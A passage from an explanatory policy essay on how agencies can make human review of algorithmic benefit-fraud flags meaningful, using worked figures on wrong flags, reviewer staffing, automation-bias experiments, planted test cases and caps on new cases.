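In its restarted search, HMRC runs the payroll check before contacting the family and keeps paying parents while they reply. An agency has to make choices like these before a reviewer opens a file, and early mistakes limit what later safeguards can do.

### Is review the right remedy?

Suppose Ruth's agency expects 24,000 flags from its annual comparison and finds from a random sample that 60 per cent are correct. That leaves 9,600 wrong flags. If reviewers catch 40 per cent of them, roughly the rate that the flight simulator and Allegheny County results suggest, 5,760 people will face a penalty they don't deserve.

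Suppose the agency narrows the rule so that the program compares earnings only for weeks when a person was claiming, and this removes half the wrong flags. With the same reviewers, the number of people wrongly penalised falls to 2,880. To get that result by review alone, the agency would have to raise the catch rate from 40 to 70 per cent, and the experiments don't show an easy way to do that. The narrower rule also leaves reviewers with 4,800 fewer files. However, it may miss some real overpayments, and if it removes the most obvious mistakes, reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of those that remain.

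Better data can have a similar effect, and agencies may already have access to it. The Congressional Research Service reports that US agencies attributed about $766 billion of overpayments in 2021–24 to problems with data access. About 73 per cent of that came from failing to consult data the agencies could already access. These figures measure overpayments rather than wrong flags, but an agency that doesn't check available records will make both mistakes.

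Green suggests that agencies decide how much to rely on software by asking how much discretion a decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that task. When a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, he would rely mainly on the software, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. When a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, he would leave it to people alone. In intermediate cases, he would have people decide by default and add the algorithm only if tests show that it helps them.

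Ruth's case needs little discretion, but the program is unreliable, so the obvious remedy is to use fortnightly payroll data. The decision about Öztürk required a great deal of discretion, which a better list of names would not have provided.

Some systems should not exist, even with excellent reviewers. Green argues that accurate face recognition could still expand surveillance unjustly, and that effective human oversight would make it harder for critics to get such a system withdrawn. People disagree about which systems these are, but Green's basic point is sound, because a reviewer who checks whether each match is correct has no chance to question whether the agency should be searching at all.

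### Choose the evidence before contacting anyone

To choose independent evidence, an agency can start from the legal rule, ask what fact would make a flag wrong, and find out who holds a record of that fact. The US Privacy Act, in the text published by GovInfo, already requires some of this for database matches. It generally bars agencies from cutting a federal benefit because of a match until they have independently verified the information. For income, the agency must confirm the amount, whether the person actually had access to it, and when they had it, and this last check would have cleared Ruth.

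Checking takes staff time and requires the agency to collect more personal data, some of it about people who have done nothing wrong. It also fails when the new record has the same error as the old one, as may have happened with some Texas licence records. The agency should therefore test its chosen evidence on a few hundred flags whose true outcome it has established another way.

The evidence also has to be easy to use. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites five experiments with 731 participants. In these, explanations of a machine's answer reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. This suggests putting payslips next to the claim form instead of leaving them in another department's system.

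Redesigning the screen cannot replace giving reviewers more evidence. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode an AI's advice in 30.5 per cent of trials, and the advice had been right in about two-thirds of those cases. Changing how the advice was presented affected how often people followed it, but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

### Decide what happens if nobody replies

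The Privacy Act also requires the agency to send the person its findings, explain how to contest them, and wait 30 days or whatever period the programme's own rules set. The agency must meet all of these conditions, so an unanswered letter like Ruth's can't replace verification.

Continuing to pay people during the notice and checks costs money. Suppose the benefit is $400 a fortnight and the process takes eight weeks, so each person receives $1,600. With 24,000 flags at 60 per cent precision, the agency would pay about $23 million to people who are ineligible. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal auditors consider such money difficult and expensive to recover, and that recovery can cost more than the overpayment. Stopping payments first would instead withhold about $15 million from people who were entitled to it. The agency loses more money if it waits, but it can absorb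 a loss more easily than a family can go eight weeks without income. When precision is very high, stopping payments first may be the better choice.

The law has gaps that matter for enforcement. An agency can skip the wait if it decides that the delay would threaten public health or safety. An internal board can excuse it from verifying certain benefit data if there is high confidence that the data are accurate. A Department of Justice guide lists matches that these protections don't cover, including some for tax administration and some that gather evidence against named people already under investigation. An agency can still apply the same safeguards voluntarily in those cases.

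A generous default can also fail. If an agency promises to continue payments until an officer decides, but employs too few officers, ineligible people will keep collecting money for months. Managers will then face pressure to let flags stop payments without an officer's decision.

### Work out how many reviewers the flags require

If a proper check takes 45 minutes on average, and a reviewer has 30 productive hours a week after meetings, training and leave, the agency can calculate how many people it needs to finish in ten weeks:

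24,000 flags × 45 minutes = 18,000 hours

18,000 ÷ (30 hours × 10 weeks) = 60 reviewers

If a budget cut leaves ten reviewers, they have 3,000 hours between them, or 7.5 minutes per flag. An officer might need five minutes to request payroll sheets and 20 more to compare them with what Ruth declared. With 7.5 minutes, the officer will probably skip the comparison, the only step that could have cleared Ruth.

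The ten reviewers could instead spend 60 weeks on the full list, or check 4,000 flags properly while the agency drops the other 20,000. Either choice keeps the review meaningful, as long as nobody loses money while waiting. If the reviewers give every file 7.5 minutes, the agency can still claim that a human looks at each case, but the flags aren't properly checked.

An average can also mislead managers. If four flags in five take 15 minutes and the fifth takes 165, the average is still 45, but a target of 45 minutes per case would push officers to abandon the difficult files. In Poland, employment advisers were formally allowed to override a program that sorted job seekers into categories. According to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. More staff would have eased the workloads but would not have stopped managers from blocking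 overrides.

A quick check at the start can reduce the total work. Suppose officers spend five minutes comparing each of the 24,000 flags with payroll records, and this clears 22 per cent of them, the share that HMRC's simpler payroll check cleared. The check takes 2,000 hours and saves 3,960 hours of full reviews, so the agency needs six or seven fewer people.

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said publicly that cuts to staff and contractors had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" at his agency (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back, under conditions that included minimal privileges for the tools, a good risk-management framework, prior analysis of the agency's networks and continuous monitoring. At the same event, Ajay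 Phogat, a senior technology adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop.

Rojas's conditions concern network security, and the remarks that Will quotes are not about benefit cuts or other penalties, so it would be wrong to cite them as an admission that the department punishes people without review. Rojas's point about resources applies to enforcement, but his safeguards don't transfer well. Monitoring a network can show that a program opened a file it shouldn't have, but not that Ruth was out of work in winter. An agency that can't staff its reviews should act on fewer flags.

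Agencies can also save staff time by checking only a sample of flags, which works for small charges they can refund. Sampling is a weak safeguard for anything more serious because, as the EDPS points out, people outside the sample get no review, and even those in it may be harmed before anyone checks their case.

### Five measures inside the review

Once reviewers have evidence and time, an agency can add measures to help them use both. The hours below are rough estimates for the 24,000 flags, based on invented but plausible assumptions.

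| Measure | Extra hours | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement before seeing the program's result | 2,000 | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing | 800 | A few related experiments, otherwise reasoning |
| Second reviewer for every upheld flag | 15,100 | Mostly reasoning |
| 100 planted wrong flags | 75, plus preparation | Long use in other fields |
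| Cap on new cases until the catch rate is known | None, but savings arrive later | Reasoning |

**Recording a judgement first.** The officer uses Ruth's payslips to work out what Ruth was owed, writes down the figure, and only then sees the $2,600 debt that the program calculated. This order matters because, as Ghanem writes about software security, someone who reads a machine's result before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it. The officer would still know that the program had flagged the file, because only flagged files reach her. If one unflagged file were mixed in for every nine flagged ones, she could not tell this from a file's arrival. Adding the unflagged files accounts for the 2,000 hours in the table.

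In the research reviewed in *AI Watchdog*, measures like this reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in one-off decisions. But in an experiment with 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three such measures failed, especially among participants less inclined to effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found the most effective measures frustrating, and that too much friction can worsen performance. Officers with a quota might enter a guess. Even then, the agency would learn something from how often they changed their first answer to match the program's.

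Asking officers to spend two minutes writing their reasons, whether they agree with a flag or reject it, removes the imbalance in Britain's IPIC tool, which required an explanation only for rejections. The wording of the question also matters. The same paper on forcing measures describes research in which asking people why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced their over-reliance on it. A form could therefore ask what evidence would clear the person and where the officer looked for it. Officers may paste in a stock sentence, but a supervisor can find repeated text with a simple search.

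**A second reviewer.** The EDPS distinguishes between a second person who checks the first one's decision and two people who judge the case separately without seeing each other's answers. Separate judgements are better at avoiding a shared mistake, but the gain is smaller than it looks. Suppose each reviewer misses 60 per cent of wrong flags. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 36 per cent. But some wrong flags are harder than others. If each reviewer misses 30 per cent of the easy half and 90 per cent of the hard half, the average is still 60 per cent, yet both will miss

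(0.3 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) ÷ 2 = 45%

Ghanem uses the same reasoning to show why two checks on a piece of software often fail together. In the benefits example, a second reviewer would reduce the number of wrongly upheld flags from 5,760 to 4,320, but catching each one would take more than ten hours of work. That could be worthwhile before an arrest or the loss of someone's only income, but for most flags the narrower rule achieves more with less work. A second reviewer is most useful when they have evidence the first one lacked, because the new evidence can make the hard cases easier.

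**Planted wrong flags.** Airport X-ray machines routinely show screeners fictional threats at unpredictable moments and give immediate feedback on whether the screeners spotted them, according to the EDPS. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) gives a medical precedent from the United States, where samples with known but undisclosed results are tested alongside patients' samples, with sanctions for those who don't comply. Reviewing 100 planted files would take a benefits agency only 75 hours, though inventing believable ones would take longer.

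Because feedback changes how reviewers behave, the agency should keep training cases separate from test cases. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out a more serious limit, which is that planted errors measure only whether reviewers detect the types of error someone thought to plant. An agency that had never heard of income averaging would not have planted a case like Ruth's, so the agency also needs to re-examine a random sample of real decisions.

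Reviewers also need to know whether their rejections had any effect. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors disliked the repetition and couldn't tell whether their corrections changed anything. Letting them filter conversations and share examples with colleagues made the work better, but they remained unsure whether it mattered. The study was very small and didn't measure how many errors the tutors caught, but telling an officer that her rejection restored someone's payment takes almost no effort.

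**A cap on new cases** limits how many people an agency penalises wrongly before it finds out how poor its review is. In the benefits example, an agency that acts on all 24,000 flags will wrongly penalise 5,760 people. If it stops after 1,000 flags to measure the catch rate, it will wrongly penalise 240. After its first rollout went wrong, HMRC restarted with a limit of 50 new enquiries a week.

Simple arithmetic supports a cap, but the measured catch rate is only valid for the process the agency tested. HMRC's pilot used experienced staff, an early payroll check and one year of travel data, and the rollout changed all three. After any such change, the agency should restore the cap until it has measured the catch rate again. It should also choose the first cases at random, with extra cases from small groups that could have unusual problems, such as families in Northern Ireland.

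An agency also needs to decide in advance what it will do if the results are bad. The ICO suggests agreeing on a fallback, such as a manual process, and how long to use it while developers repair the system.

### Green's alternative: evidence and approval before use

All of these measures let the agency decide whether its own review is good enough. Green would take that decision away from the agency for high-stakes systems. The agency would first publish a written case for using the algorithm, covering whether any level of accuracy could justify using it, how much discretion the decision needs, and how the algorithm performed in testing. Human oversight would be assumed not to work by default, so the agency would also have to show that people can oversee the algorithm and that combining the two improves decisions.

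The evidence would come in stages. Developers would start with quick, cheap experiments on members of the public to find problems and try out fixes. Still in a laboratory, they would then test the most promising version on the officials who would use it. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring, for instance by checking whether overrides differ by race.

A democratic body would then have to approve the plan. For local agencies, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must report to the council on any surveillance technology they want, discuss it at a public meeting and win a vote before using it. For state and federal agencies, he proposes the procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and explains how its final version responds to them.

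Some people who work on fraud prevention also want evidence about reviewers. Ugale, who runs a non-profit that works on the integrity of public spending, argues in *Bias in the Loop* (2026) that pilots and audits of anti-fraud tools should examine how staff use the results, as well as whether the model is accurate.

Testing a review takes a modest amount of staff time, though that time is the most immediate objection to it. Investigating a random sample of 400 flags for three hours each takes 1,200 hours, about 7 per cent of the time needed to review all 24,000, and helps show whether the rest of that time is worth spending. A town using one small system would find it harder to fund such tests, so a sensible law would let agencies share results, but only if they use the same software, evidence and type of staff.

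Delay is a stronger objection. If a system would stop $5 million a month in real overpayments, six months of testing and consultation could cost $30 million, and some fraudsters would escape entirely. A capped pilot would recover part of that money while the agency gathers evidence. In an emergency, such as a sudden wave of false claims, the legislature could allow temporary use with payments continuing by default. That permission should expire, because agencies would be tempted to declare emergencies too often.

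Political feasibility is the hardest problem. Officials who have promised to crack down on fraud have little reason to fund a study that might embarrass them, and the people most likely to be wrongly flagged often have little influence. Requiring public approval could make matters worse, because voters may approve a harsh system aimed at an unpopular minority. Green partly addresses this by ruling out some uses before any vote. He defends public approval mainly on grounds of democratic accountability, which is a good reason for it but not evidence that it would reduce wrong flags. Testing reviewers is more directly related to accuracy, and a legislature could require it without requiring public approval.

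Since 1988, US federal agencies have generally needed a written agreement before matching their records for benefit programmes. The agreement must set out how the agency will verify matches, and a board of senior officials must approve it, usually after seeing a cost-benefit analysis. The agency must then send a copy to Congress and wait 30 days. The agreement expires after at most 18 months, and the board can renew it for up to a year without a further review only if the programme hasn't changed. A similar expiry rule would be useful for any flagging system.

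However, the analysis has to show that matching is likely to save money, not that reviewers catch wrong flags. The government can also remove the requirement. PolicyRisk (2026) summarises a Treasury notice that waives matching agreements for the Do Not Pay system from September 2025 to September 2029. A separate part of the law requires agencies to verify a match before cutting a benefit, but without an agreement, outsiders lose the document in which the agencies would have had to explain how they planned to verify matches.
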